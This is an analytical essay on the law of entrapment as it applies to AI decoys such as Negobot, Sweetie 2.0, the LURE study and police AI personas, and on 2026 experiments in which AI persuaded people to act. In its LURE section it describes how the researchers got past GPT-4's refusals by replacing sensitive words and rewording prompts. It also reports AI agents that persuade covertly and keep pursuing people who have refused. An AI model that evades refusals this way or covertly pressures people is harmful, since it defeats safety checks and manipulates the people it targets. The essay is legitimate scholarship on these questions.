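Negobot attracted press attention in July 2013. John Carr, who advised the British government on child protection, told the BBC that an undercover operation must not "cross a line into entrapment", because this would ruin any prosecution. Scharr (2013), in *'Lolita' chatbot catches online predators*, reported his remarks and noted that the researchers had announced no plans to change how the agent pursued people. According to an article on NSS, Carr also worried that the software could entice people into doing things they might not otherwise do. This second objection is more serious because it would apply even if no case reached a court.

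The nearest thing to a reply is an email from Carlos Laorden, one of Negobot's designers, quoted in HuffPost's *Negobot, 'Virtual Lolita,' Uses Game Theory To Bust Child Predators*. He wrote that the legal implications needed analysis before anyone deployed Negobot. He also described it as a filter to help the police decide where to open an official investigation, and said it would not replace specialist officers. The Independent's *Virtual Lolita poses as schoolgirl aged 14 to trap online paedophiles* reports that the team already had a collaboration agreement with the Basque police.

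Laorden's answer deals with part of the problem. If police officers decide whether to investigate, a mistaken score does less harm than if it led straight to a charge. But they would still need to know whether a man had reached level +3 unprompted or after the agent had pleaded with him to come back, and the level alone would not show this. Laorden did not defend the pursuit of people who had stopped answering.

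The designers could have removed that pursuit without changing the rest of the system by ending the chat when the other person wanted to leave. They would have missed some cautious offenders. Two staged conversations can't show how many they would have missed, or how many harmless people the pleading would have drawn back.

### Sweetie and the men who wrote first

Terre des Hommes created Sweetie to expose what it called webcam child sex tourism, in which men in richer countries pay for children in poorer ones to perform sexual acts on camera. The abuse leaves little evidence once the connection closes. When the charity began its research, it could document only six successful prosecutions worldwide.

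The avatar was a computer-animated ten-year-old Filipino girl. A human operator held the conversations and gathered information about people who contacted the girl and asked for webcam sex. By the charity's count, about 20,000 people approached Sweetie in ten weeks. Hans Guyt, who led the project, writes in the foreword to *Sweetie 2.0* (edited by van der Hof, Georgieva and colleagues, 2019) that researchers identified 1,000 of them, in 71 countries. They used publicly available online information, such as Facebook accounts.

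Whether the researchers could identify a man depended partly on how careless he was with his accounts, so the 1,000 they identified don't measure how many of the 20,000 would have committed an offence. It would be more useful to know how many men left when they learned the girl's age, but that number is missing here, as it is for Project Raphael.

The evidence is better on what these men would have done without Sweetie. Real victims receive up to 200 sexual solicitations an hour, according to van der Hof and colleagues, so opportunities to offend were plainly common in these chat rooms. Most of the men who asked Sweetie for webcam sex could have asked a real child instead, and many probably had. The avatar is therefore unlikely to have caused many of the first requests, but an operator's later messages could still have influenced how far a man went.

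The charity's staff decided whom to report and gave the 1,000 files to Europol, the European Union's police agency. The first conviction followed in Australia in 2014. Guyt also mentions arrests and convictions in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom.

Police agencies had mixed views of this help. The BBC's *Computer-generated 'Sweetie' catches online predators* quotes a Europol spokesman who thought only law enforcement agencies should run investigations with "intrusive surveillance measures". An official of Britain's National Crime Agency agreed that specialists should do such work, but praised the campaign for raising awareness.

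### Sweetie 2.0 and its warnings

A human operator can hold only a few conversations at once, so Terre des Hommes commissioned an automated version from Tracks Inspector, a software company in The Hague. Buwalda, who helped replace its chat software as a student intern, describes the system in *Open source systems for dialogue systems* (2017). The original software matched each incoming message against a database of expected inputs and chose one of the prepared replies. It repeated itself too often and could not track what stage a conversation had reached. These faults could reveal that it was a bot, and chat rooms then banned it.

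Like Negobot, Sweetie 2.0 waits for somebody to write to it. It then tries to make the person aware that he is talking to a child, find out whether he wants sexual contact and would pay for it, and obtain his contact details. When it achieves one of these goals, it steers the conversation towards the others. The system treats everyone who writes to it as a "person of interest", but human operators read the chat histories and mark who is relevant. They can also switch off the bot in any conversation and continue it themselves.

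Van der Hof and colleagues call Sweetie 2.0 fully autonomous. Stănilă, in *Memories of the Future*, considers it a hybrid that still relies on people, and Buwalda's account supports her. The bot can hold a conversation alone, but a person judges the result.

The order of the goals matters a lot for entrapment. If the agent discusses payment first and reveals the age later, it repeats the weakness of the Raphael chats. The designers could avoid this by requiring the agent to meet the first goal before pursuing the other two. It also matters who mentions money, because a man who offers to pay reveals more about himself than one who accepts a price the agent named.

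Sweetie 2.0 also differs from Negobot in giving its operators an option short of reporting a suspect. The system can send him a message warning of the legal consequences if he continues. Terre des Hommes wanted these messages to frighten people off early, and Guyt quotes several police forces as saying that "we cannot arrest our way out of this problem".

The case for the warnings rests partly on a theory that offenders move in stages from curiosity, through regularly viewing and collecting child pornography, to abusing children. About a quarter of viewers are said to reach the last stage. This figure for viewers may not apply to men in chat rooms, and it does not show that a warning stops anyone. Still, a warning limits the damage if the agent has misjudged or provoked somebody, because that person receives an unpleasant message instead of a criminal charge.

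### Offences against a child who does not exist

Before building a tool for the police, the charity needed to know whether talking to Sweetie was a crime. *Legal Aspects of Sweetie 2.0* (Schermer, Georgieva and colleagues, 2016), a study by researchers at Leiden and Tilburg universities, compared the laws of 19 jurisdictions. All 19 had outlawed webcam sex with a real minor in some way, but many offences are worded for a victim who is a real minor, and Sweetie was not a person.

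In the Philippines, where the avatar supposedly lived, most sexual offences against children require a real child, as Dizon explains in *Substantive and procedural legislation in the Philippines*. He finds only four that a person might commit by talking to Sweetie 2.0: cybersex, attempted cybersex, grooming and luring. The Philippine police may normally investigate only when somebody has committed a crime, is committing one or is about to, so at first they could use the software only for those four offences. The country's child pornography law does cover computer-generated images that look like a child, but Dizon thinks this wider definition applies only to pornography.

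Where the full offence needs a real child, a prosecutor may be able to charge an attempt, but must then overcome the doctrine of impossible attempts. This doctrine concerns people who try to commit a crime that cannot succeed, such as a thief who reaches into an empty pocket. England has moved towards treating decoys like real victims. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, a man who believes he is grooming a child but is writing to an adult faces the same charge as if the child were real. The guidance also applies to evidence from activist groups if it is strong enough. However, it refers to adult decoys, and applying it to a decoy with no person behind it would extend it further.

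If there is no real child, the case depends almost entirely on what the defendant believed and intended. The prosecution has to prove both from a conversation that the agent helped to write, so the log must show when the agent stated its supposed age and who first proposed anything sexual.

National laws on undercover agents pose a separate difficulty because, as Stănilă notes, they assume the agent is human. She thinks a court could stretch them to cover the first Sweetie, because a person chose every word, but not the automated Sweetie 2.0. On her reading, the 2016 comparison concluded that Sweetie 2.0 did not meet the legal requirements for a recognised investigative tool.

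The Leiden and Tilburg researchers also asked how each country's entrapment rules would limit the software. In the Netherlands, the limits depend partly on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. *Substantive and Procedural Legislation in the Netherlands* (Schermer, Koops and van der Hof, 2019) draws on *Teixeira de Castro* and later cases about whether investigators stayed passive. There is a good argument that an agent is passive if it lets the suspect write first and raise the subject of sex, but the argument weakens each time the agent steers the conversation towards one of its goals.

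### LURE: a language model as a customer

Yao, Xu and colleagues built LURE to study people who sell sexual video chats on the messaging service Telegram (*The Imitation Game*, 2025). Criminals record some of these chats to blackmail the customers.

In the first of three phases, the system sends suggestive phrases to Telegram's directory bots, which work like search engines, and follows links from one channel to the next. It uses a language model to classify whether each channel promotes such services, based on the latest posts, and people check the doubtful cases. In the second phase, the system records which accounts posted the relevant messages. In the third, it writes to those accounts.

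The opening message asks what the seller's services cost without naming a service, so that he has to say what he offers. Once he replies, OpenAI's GPT-4 takes over, with instructions to play a casual customer, keep its messages short and move towards a transaction. The system also extracts text from images, where sellers often put payment details. It stops when the seller gives a means of payment, stops answering or blocks the account, or when the model refuses three times to write a reply.

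LURE messaged 120 accounts, 53 of which the researchers classed as active sellers. Of these 53, 30 disclosed a means of payment, eight broke off the conversation, and 15 never answered the opening message. The median conversation lasted three rounds, and the longest lasted five. The 30 sellers gave 62 payment details, about two fifths of them in images.

The researchers conclude that the model passed as human in 30 of 53 cases (56.6 per cent). Leaving out the 15 accounts that never replied raises the share to 79 per cent. But neither figure really measures whether the sellers were fooled, because a seller loses nothing by sending a payment code to a customer he suspects of being a bot, and some sellers used bots themselves. None of the eight sellers who broke off contact said they had recognised a bot.

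The results are more informative about pressure. LURE succeeded with most of the sellers who replied, using only a few short messages and no sad story, deadline or unusual reward. An investigator may not need to persuade someone who is already in business.

The researchers also read every message before LURE sent it, and they ended a conversation if the seller seemed unwilling or uncomfortable. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and a law professor advised them. They bought nothing, deleted the data afterwards and shared none of it with third parties, so the study produced no reports to the police.

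The researchers kept the study small because reviewing the messages took so much work, but they ultimately aim to run such agents in large numbers and waste sellers' time. The paper does not explain who would read the messages at that scale.

Another feature of LURE would become more dangerous without a reviewer. To stop GPT-4 from refusing, the system replaced sensitive words before passing text to the model, so "nude chat" became "chat". If the model still refused, the system reworded its instructions and tried again. A refusal can be a sign that a conversation has gone too far, although some of these refusals no doubt obstructed legitimate research needlessly. A model that receives only harmless substitutes is less likely to refuse.

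### Waiting, pursuing and answering an advertisement

Negobot was probably more likely than LURE to manufacture an offence, although only LURE sent the first message. Waiting to be contacted protects a person only until he starts a conversation. After that, he needs protection from an agent that introduces the crime itself or keeps pursuing him when he tries to leave, and Negobot could do both to a man who had only made small talk. LURE approached only people who appeared to have offered the service already, and it left them alone if they were reluctant.

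An advertisement is good evidence for several reasons. The seller wrote it before he heard from the investigator, so it helps to prove the early predisposition that prosecutors could not prove in *Jacobson*. It can supply the reasonable suspicion that Canadian police need. A decoy that asks his price also behaves like any other customer, which was Lord Nicholls's test in *Looseley*. Most importantly, the seller would probably have made the same deal with somebody else if the decoy had not written to him, whereas a stranger who has advertised nothing may never receive another such offer.

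The argument fails if the advertisement does not offer what the agent asks for. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that paid sexual video chat is a legal grey area in many countries. An agent that proposed money laundering or blackmail to someone who sells it lawfully would be approaching a person who has shown no readiness to commit either crime. Similarly, someone who advertises a small amount of a drug has not offered to supply a kilogram.

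Old advertisements are also weaker evidence, as Sherman's old convictions were. An agent that searches years of posts will find people who have since stopped, and for some of them its message may be the first temptation in a long time. This risk would be lower if the post were recent, or if the seller named the service himself in reply to a vague question.

LURE's filter could also mistake satire or bait for a real offer, which is why people checked its doubtful cases. The system also treated a model's refusal to classify a channel as a sign that the channel might be relevant. A refusal shows that the text contained sensitive words, but a support group for victims of sexual blackmail might use many of the same words. This was a reasonable way for a research project with human reviewers to avoid missing channels, but a refusal would be poor grounds for sending an undercover agent to somebody.

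Such a filter would struggle with Daniel's forum post about his employer's poor security. A language model that had to answer yes or no might well class the post as an offer, and every later step would then treat him as a seller. A vague question about his prices would have exposed the mistake immediately, because he had none. An agent with LURE's rules would have stopped at his first refusal, while one with Negobot's would have tried harder.

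Even a genuine advertisement justifies approaching only the person who placed it. Some sellers have to bring in somebody else to fill an order, so a decoy's request may cause a new person to offend, as the informant's request did in *Akbay*. In the trade Sweetie was built to expose, the person supplying the service would be a child, so a decoy customer who went through with an order could cause the abuse he was investigating. LURE ended its conversations once it had the payment details, before anybody had to perform.

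## Overwatch and other AI personas used by police

Unlike LURE, a research project that gave nothing to the police, Overwatch is a product that the New York company Massive Blue sells to them. Its AI personas are invented people who have their own social media accounts and chat with suspects. Most public knowledge of Overwatch comes from documents that the news outlets 404 Media and WIRED obtained through dozens of records requests and reported on in April 2025.

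### What the documents establish

Police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for the technology, according to 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*. The company markets its personas as "lifelike virtual agents" that infiltrate criminal networks. The targets include suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists. Overwatch's executive director, a retired Border Patrol chief, had described the product more narrowly in a biography he submitted to Congress, calling it a platform that "combats human trafficking and online extortion" (Clem, 2024).

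Each persona has a life story. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) describes Heidi, a lonely, divorced 36-year-old activist, and Jason, a shy teenager whose parents came from Ecuador. Others pose as escorts, money launderers or people who blackmail victims with sexual images. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI personas go undercover for cops online* also lists a pimp and an "external recruiter for protests".

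Overwatch first scans open social media for possible suspects and then adopts a persona to talk to them, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*. The same product can therefore help choose the targets and talk to them. LURE at least looked for an advertisement, but Massive Blue has kept its methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell what sort of post is enough for Overwatch to flag someone as a possible suspect.

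The best-documented customer is Pinal County, Arizona. Liberty Nation reports that the county's contract cost $360,000, which the state's Department of Public Safety paid from a grant for preventing human trafficking. The contract covered round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 personas. Criminal Legal News puts the cost at nearly half a million dollars, but the lower figure is probably safer because it refers to a particular contract.

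When Kevin Cavanaugh, then an elected county supervisor, asked the chief deputy to explain the programme, the deputy said he could not go into detail because "it's essentially trade secrets". Massive Blue's founder told reporters that disclosing proprietary information could jeopardise investigations and endanger victims. The company would not say which departments used Overwatch or how many arrests it had produced. *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, Koebler's request to the county for its training materials and presentations on the product, is marked as rejected.

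Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a list of active personas would help traffickers avoid them. But a supervisor who has to approve the spending could learn how the agent responds to a refusal without learning any persona's name.

As of summer 2024, Overwatch had led to no known arrests. The Pinal County sheriff confirmed that his office had made none after six months, although it was following a lead in an arson case. Malwarebytes still reported none in May 2025. Perhaps the personas were unconvincing, or they were careful and found nobody who would offend. The police may also have wanted intelligence more than arrests. Colquitt argued about ordinary stings that the entrapment defence matters little when the police don't need a conviction.

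Police departments can still buy such personas. In August 2026, the public radio programme Here & Now covered a company offering them to departments across the United States (*AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues*, 2026). No arrest or court filing based on an Overwatch conversation seems to have become public since the first reports, so apparently no judge has reviewed such a conversation.

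The activist personas raise concerns about entrapment as well as the First Amendment, which protects speech and protest. An agent posing as a buyer of stolen data can ask for something illegal that its target may already be selling. But when the target is organising a lawful protest, the agent can find an offence only if somebody suggests one. Judge Jacobs made a similar point about Cromitie, whose general anger became a plan only after months with an informant. A persona playing a lonely activist who wants her new friend to prove his commitment would run this risk. One that only listens would avoid it, though it would still be spying on lawful politics.

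### A generated face and a typed reply

In reports of police using "AI personas", often only the picture is AI-generated. In September 2026 Officer McKailey Scott, who works with an FBI task force, opened an account on the dating app Taimi under the name "Caleb". Scott used an AI-generated image of a teenage boy and listed no age. The unit running the investigation, in Livonia, Michigan, is also called LURE but has no connection with the Telegram study.

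According to the affidavit described in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026), a man wrote to Caleb, moved the chat to WhatsApp and asked his age. Scott answered that Caleb was 15, and the man said he was interested. They exchanged explicit messages for days, and the police arrested the man when he arrived to meet Caleb. The summary above the article calls Caleb an "AI persona", but Scott wrote Caleb's messages.

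Officers in Connecticut have used software that makes an adult's face look younger. The Advocate's *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) reports that a Bloomfield officer told a 24-year-old man she was 14 and sent him altered pictures of herself. He allegedly continued the conversation in explicit terms. In Hartford, a detective put three altered photographs of herself in an advertisement on a website that police suspected of promoting commercial sex, including with minors. Three men replied and came to a hotel after she told them she was 15, and police charged all three.

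| Police operation | What the AI produced | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| Livonia | Caleb's picture | An officer |
| Bloomfield | Younger versions of the officer's face | The officer |
| Hartford | Three photographs for an advertisement | A detective |
| Overwatch | Profile pictures and conversation, according to its marketing | Software, with an unknown amount of human review |

Of these four, only Overwatch is supposed to have an agent that chooses its own words, as Negobot and Sweetie 2.0 did. The arrests in Michigan and Connecticut are evidence that a synthetic picture can convince people, but they provide no evidence about how a conversational agent affects a suspect or whether officers can supervise one.

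The picture can still affect how fair the test is. Ramelson was right that the York police's photographs showed someone older than the stated ages. A face that fits the stated age gives the suspect better information and makes it harder for him to claim that he thought he was talking to an adult. Software could just as easily give a supposed 14-year-old the face of a 20-year-old woman, and a court should then be less confident that the suspect believed she was 14.

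Felipe Rodriguez, a retired New York detective who teaches criminal justice, expects defence lawyers to argue entrapment because the picture "isn't even real". That argument is weak by itself. Mike Lawlor, a former prosecutor, told The Advocate that police may deceive suspects about their own age. He compared the altered photographs to an officer who waits on a corner in a drug market until a driver pulls up and asks the price.

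Lawlor's comparison suits Livonia fairly well. The man wrote first and asked Caleb's age after a few minutes, whereas the Raphael officers usually disclosed the decoy's age once they had agreed a transaction. As far as Cole's account shows, the Livonia police had no earlier grounds for suspecting the man or the app's users. American law doesn't require any, but a Canadian judge would want to know why the police had chosen a dating app with so many lawful users. The comparison also becomes less apt as the decoy talks more, because the officer on the corner says almost nothing, while a conversational agent may send hundreds of messages.

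### An agent run by the police

If a police force installs a conversational agent on its own computers and uses it to talk to Daniel as Marta, the force is legally the speaker. Software has no legal personality and cannot be an informer with a will of its own, so a court could not attribute the words to anyone else. The ruling in *Jacobson* would have been the same if a machine had written the postal inspectors' letters.

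The case is harder when the agent disobeys. The force has told it to accept the first refusal, but after Daniel goes silent it offers him 9,000 dollars. The officers can honestly say that they neither wanted nor expected this. But in *Sherman*, ignorance of Kalchinian's methods did not excuse the government. Sykes's definition of inducement depends on the risk to Daniel, which is the same whether an officer approved the second offer or a model improvised it.

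The officers' honesty could count for more in England, where judges consider good faith among other factors. There is also some case for leniency under the objective test, because stopping a prosecution to discipline the police achieves less when they tried to prevent the misconduct. But the force chose the model, decided how much to test it, and could have held its messages for approval. If courts excused every unexpected message, forces would have a reason to learn as little as possible about the agents they use.

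The developer of the underlying model may have trained it to be persistent without having the police in mind, and that would not normally make the developer part of the state. This hardly matters for Daniel's defence, because he encountered that persistence in a police operation. His lawyer would still have a practical reason to care about the developer, which may hold the only records that explain the agent's behaviour.

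### An agent run by a vendor

Under another arrangement, a company runs the agent and a county pays for the service. The company's staff might write the personas, watch the conversations and send the sheriff a list of names. Outsourcing this work should not remove the entrapment defence. A contractor paid by the police to talk to suspects has a closer tie to the state than Kalchinian, who was unpaid. The company can't change that by calling its staff independent or its software proprietary.

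A contract with a vendor makes it harder to find out what happened. Daniel has Marta's messages on his phone, so he can show his lawyer that she came back after he refused. He does not have her instructions, and he cannot know who else was working for the county. With 50 personas available, a vendor could have Marta withdraw politely and then send personas posing as an old colleague with money troubles, a recruiter and another broker. Each conversation would look restrained to a court that read it alone.

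The county would therefore need records that connect all the personas someone met, including those that reported nothing. Criminal Legal News asks whether Overwatch's message logs carry digital signatures, which would reveal later changes, and whether detectives could leave out some exchanges. Nobody has publicly answered either question. If the sheriff's staff receive only the company's summary, they may be unable to tell a court what the agent said first.

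The vendor also has its own interests. A fixed price, such as the $360,000 reported for Pinal County, is better than a fee for each arrest because the company loses no money directly when a target refuses. But the company presumably wants the county to renew, and six months without an arrest would make renewal harder to sell. Emanuel Maiberg, one of the 404 Media reporters, suggested to Malwarebytes that buyers consider unproven technology against human trafficking partly because the extent of the problem is so unclear. The same uncertainty makes it hard to check whether a vendor has found traffickers or tempted people into posing as them.

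The timing of the contract also matters. If a company ran personas before any police force had asked or paid for them, and later sold the results to one, it would have a fair argument that it had acted privately. A prosecutor could add that the suspect was already willing to commit the crime when the police first heard of him. Courts would have to decide whether a company that finds suspects in the hope of selling the results to the police is really independent of the police.

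### Predator hunters

Private groups have run stings with human decoys for years. Dozens across the United States now pose as children online, arrange meetings with adults and livestream the confrontations. *As 'child predator hunters' go viral, states grapple with the risks* (Watford, 2026) reports that some law enforcement officials fear these tactics jeopardise criminal investigations and public safety. The groups say they are protecting children.

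Vigilante predator-catching groups have grown quickly. Anchorage Daily News' *How vigilante predator catchers are infiltrating the criminal justice system* (2022) cites a Washington Post count of at least 160 American groups active over three years, and more than 920 amateur stings in 2022 by September. Britain has had over 150 teams. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, these hunters wait for an adult to start the sexual talk and remind him that he is writing to a child. If all the teams keep to this, they are more restrained than Negobot.

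Prosecutors often can't use the evidence the groups bring them. *Caught on camera, but not charged* (Goulding and Divin, 2026) reports that police and prosecutors around Houston say civilian evidence frequently falls short of the legal standard. In an Oklahoma case described in The Watonga Republican's *Predator Hunters’ Tactics Concern Police, Advocates*, a court dismissed charges against a man nearly four months after a group had filmed him. Members of the group attributed the dismissal to his mental disability, which one of them called a technicality. If they were right about the reason, it was far more than a technicality, because a disability may make a person easier to lead and bears on whether he understood the conversation at all.

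These cases failed for reasons other than entrapment. The federal courts would probably deny an entrapment defence to anyone tempted by a purely private group, partly because both opinions in *Sorrells* were concerned with how officials behave, which is not at issue when a neighbour suggests the crime.

Another argument is that a private tempter who goes too far can be prosecuted himself. If a real broker talks Daniel into selling the records, both men are guilty, whereas an officer who does the same is only doing his job. The argument is weaker for hunters, who want evidence but don't want the crime to succeed. They may be exempt from the limits on police and also avoid being charged as accomplices.

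The rule is also a poor guide to who caused the offence. Marta's messages would affect Daniel in the same way whether a sheriff, a contractor or a group of volunteers sent them. If a court denies him the defence because the senders were private volunteers, it has decided whose misconduct to punish without finding that he would have sold the records anyway.

English law leaves slightly more room to stop a case because of a private person's misconduct. In *R v TL* (2018), the Court of Appeal overturned a judge's decision to stop a case that had begun with a hunting group. The court accepted that a private person's misconduct might in principle justify a stay if it were very serious. The ordinary rules on police entrapment do not apply directly.

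### When a private group acts for the police

A defendant can get around the limit by showing that the group was working for the state. American courts have developed much of the reasoning on this question in cases about searches, because the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches also binds only the government. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee opened a customer's luggage to look for drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration had paid him for information before, and he hoped for another reward. The Ninth Circuit treated him as the government's agent after asking whether the government knew of and accepted such conduct, and whether he meant to help the police or serve his own purpose.

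Hunters who hope to see a man arrested clearly mean to help the police, so a case about them would depend mainly on what the police knew and encouraged. Accepting a folder of messages from strangers would probably not be enough. It would be different if a detective had named the target, supplied the persona or asked for one more message to complete the charge. Regular cooperation falls between these two situations. An Indiana hunter told Anchorage Daily News that "almost every detective wants to work with us". If so, a defence lawyer should ask those detectives what they told the group to do next time.

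When a court decides whether a private organisation acts for the government, the organisation's formal duties can matter more than its informal contacts. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an internet company's automatic filter flagged an email, and an analyst at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children opened it. The centre is a private non-profit, but federal law requires it to run the national tip line and requires internet companies to report to it. The Tenth Circuit held that it was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent. Terre des Hommes had no comparable role when it gave Europol its Sweetie files, and sending a report does not by itself make a charity a police agency.

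Sometimes the police clearly run the operation and a private party publicises it. The Daily Chronicle's November 2026 printing of Watford's article includes a photograph of a Maryland sheriff with the television host Chris Hansen, whose streaming show featured several of the sheriff's stings. Entrapment law applies to those stings as usual, because the sheriff's office conducted them.

The most troublesome arrangement is a handover from a volunteer group to the police. Suppose the group's conversational agent spends three weeks persuading Daniel to sell, and the group then passes the account to a detective. The detective writes one polite message asking for the file, and Daniel sends it within the hour. The majority in *Jacobson* considered whether a man was ready to commit the crime before the government first contacted him. If the volunteers were acting privately, the government's first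 contact came after the three weeks of persuasion, and Daniel looks like a prompt and willing seller.

A judge could avoid this result with proof that the police had encouraged the group or had an understanding that it would prepare suspects for them. Without such proof, the detective's single message would probably count as an ordinary opportunity. Human volunteers can prepare only a few people at a time, because each conversation takes up someone's time, but a group with a conversational agent could prepare hundreds of people like Daniel for the same detective.

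## Experiments on whether talking to an AI makes people act

A volunteer group that spends three weeks trying to persuade Daniel turns him into an offender only if the conversation changes what he does. To measure such changes across many people, researchers randomly assign participants to a persuasive AI or a comparison conversation, then count how many in each group take a particular action. The persuasive effect is the difference between the percentages who act in each group, usually given in percentage points. If 30% of people act after a neutral chat and 50% act after a persuasive one, the effect is 20 points.

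Until recently, most studies of AI persuasion measured only what people said they believed. Several experiments published in 2026 also measured what people did, often using real petitions or money.

### Seven minutes about a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs, and then exchanged messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most participants, the model was instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth were in a control group and talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

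Afterwards everyone could sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed the button. Participants could give up at any point.

The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 points in the first experiment, with 8,000 people, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. The second experiment used some newer models and a set of prompts designed to produce action, which may explain the larger effect.

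These figures are useful for thinking about entrapment because the control group had the same opportunity to sign, so the 19.7 points measure what persuasion added. In Daniel's case, the opportunity was Marta's first plain offer, and the persuasion was everything she wrote after he refused it.

The persuasive conversation had less effect on acts that took more than a signature. In the first experiment, participants could give part of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and the conversation raised the average gift by 8 pence, or 4.9 per cent of the bonus. They could also earn money for the organisation by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this result is not statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded. The model's instructions were to obtain signatures, so the gifts and clicks were side effects. An agent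 instructed to raise money might well have raised more.

### Changing minds and prompting acts

The researchers also asked participants how strongly they supported the petition, before and after the conversation. Support rose, but the versions of the AI that raised it most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signatures was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

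These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. One is based on 15 conditions and the other on eight strategies, all of which raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so there was little variation to explain. The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so a person's change of mind may still have affected whether they signed.

The prompt that told the model to supply facts about the issue provides better evidence. In the second experiment, it was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. People in the conditions that changed attitudes were more likely to say they had learned a lot, but how much people said they had learned did not predict whether they signed.

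Two of the strategies that beat it closely resemble tactics an undercover agent uses. In one, the model asked the participant to plan when, where and how he would sign, which raised signing by 21.2 points. In the other, the model led him through a series of small verbal commitments, which raised signing by 20.6 points. Marta's request for fifty rows instead of the whole database was a small first step of the same kind.

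Planning is harder to recognise as pressure than argument is. An agent buying stolen records has to ask how and when the seller will send the file, and a court would probably read those questions as ordinary arrangements. But in the petition experiments, such questions worked at least as well as argument. A supervisor who searches a transcript only for attempts to justify the crime could therefore miss messages that helped cause it. Daniel might also sell the records while still thinking it wrong, so his lack of enthusiasm would not prove that the agent had no influence on him.

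### People who already agreed

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also compared people who had supported the petition before the conversation with those who had not. Attitudes changed mainly among non-supporters, while signing and the other acts increased mainly among existing supporters. They describe this analysis as exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the overall rise in signing.

This result could somewhat reassure a prosecutor. The AI rarely seems to have persuaded opponents to sign, which suggests that an undercover agent would most influence people already inclined towards the offence.

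A better answer for the defence is that the control group also contained sympathisers, in about the same proportion and with the same chance to sign, so sympathy cannot account for the difference between the groups. Some of the people who signed after the persuasive conversation already agreed with the petition but would not have signed it after a neutral one.

Judge Newman's test of predisposition in the Newburgh case accepted a general inclination as proof. If the petition result carries over to crime, any such test would treat the group in which an agent causes most of the offences as predisposed. Judge Sykes's definition in *Mayfield* avoids this problem because it depends on what the person would probably have done without the government.

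It also matters for choosing targets. Software that searches social media for people who sound sympathetic to an offence would find some offenders, but also people who have held that view for years without acting on it. These people may be the easiest to persuade to commit the offence.

Signing a petition is an imperfect analogy for committing a crime. Someone who agrees with a petition may not have signed it only because they never got round to it. A person inclined towards crime may be held back by conscience or fear of prison, and a short chat may do little to overcome either. But crime can also offer money, which appeals even to people with no interest in crime, while a petition offers nothing to people who oppose it. An agent proposing a profitable crime may therefore also persuade people who just need money.

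### AI against debaters and canvassers

Police would often use a conversational agent in place of an officer or informant, so it also matters how its influence compares with a person's. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

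| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | Points they shifted opinion, compared with neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition, plus paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
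| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each, at the median | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had good reasons to try, since the best in each expert group could win up to £1,000 and the debaters chose the issues. The coaching tool could show them what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old conversation. Their improvement afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance.

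In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, and it got more from each donor. An undercover agent with the same ability could increase the size of an offence as well as the number of offenders. The size of an offence can determine the sentence, as the stash-house cases showed.

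About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation, whether with an AI or a canvasser. So a donation made minutes after a persuasive chat was a poor guide to how much more the donor would give later. If offences work similarly, a sale at the end of a long conversation is weak evidence of the seller's lasting readiness to offend. The fading of the effect would not help the seller, who would already have sent the file.

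### Speed and message length

The AI in these experiments wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To see whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested a version that wrote about 55 words per reply and waited 92 seconds on average before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way.

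The likely reason is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Groups of persuaders, human or AI, that made more claims shifted opinions further. The total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims did, so false claims seem to have helped as well.

An undercover agent that posts 300 words in under a second would reveal that it isn't human, so the slowed AI is a better model for Marta than the fast one. The slowed AI still shifted opinions by nearly ten points, about as much as a coached debater did. Limiting an agent to human speed makes it only as persuasive as the most skilled people, but its operators can still run it in thousands of conversations at once.

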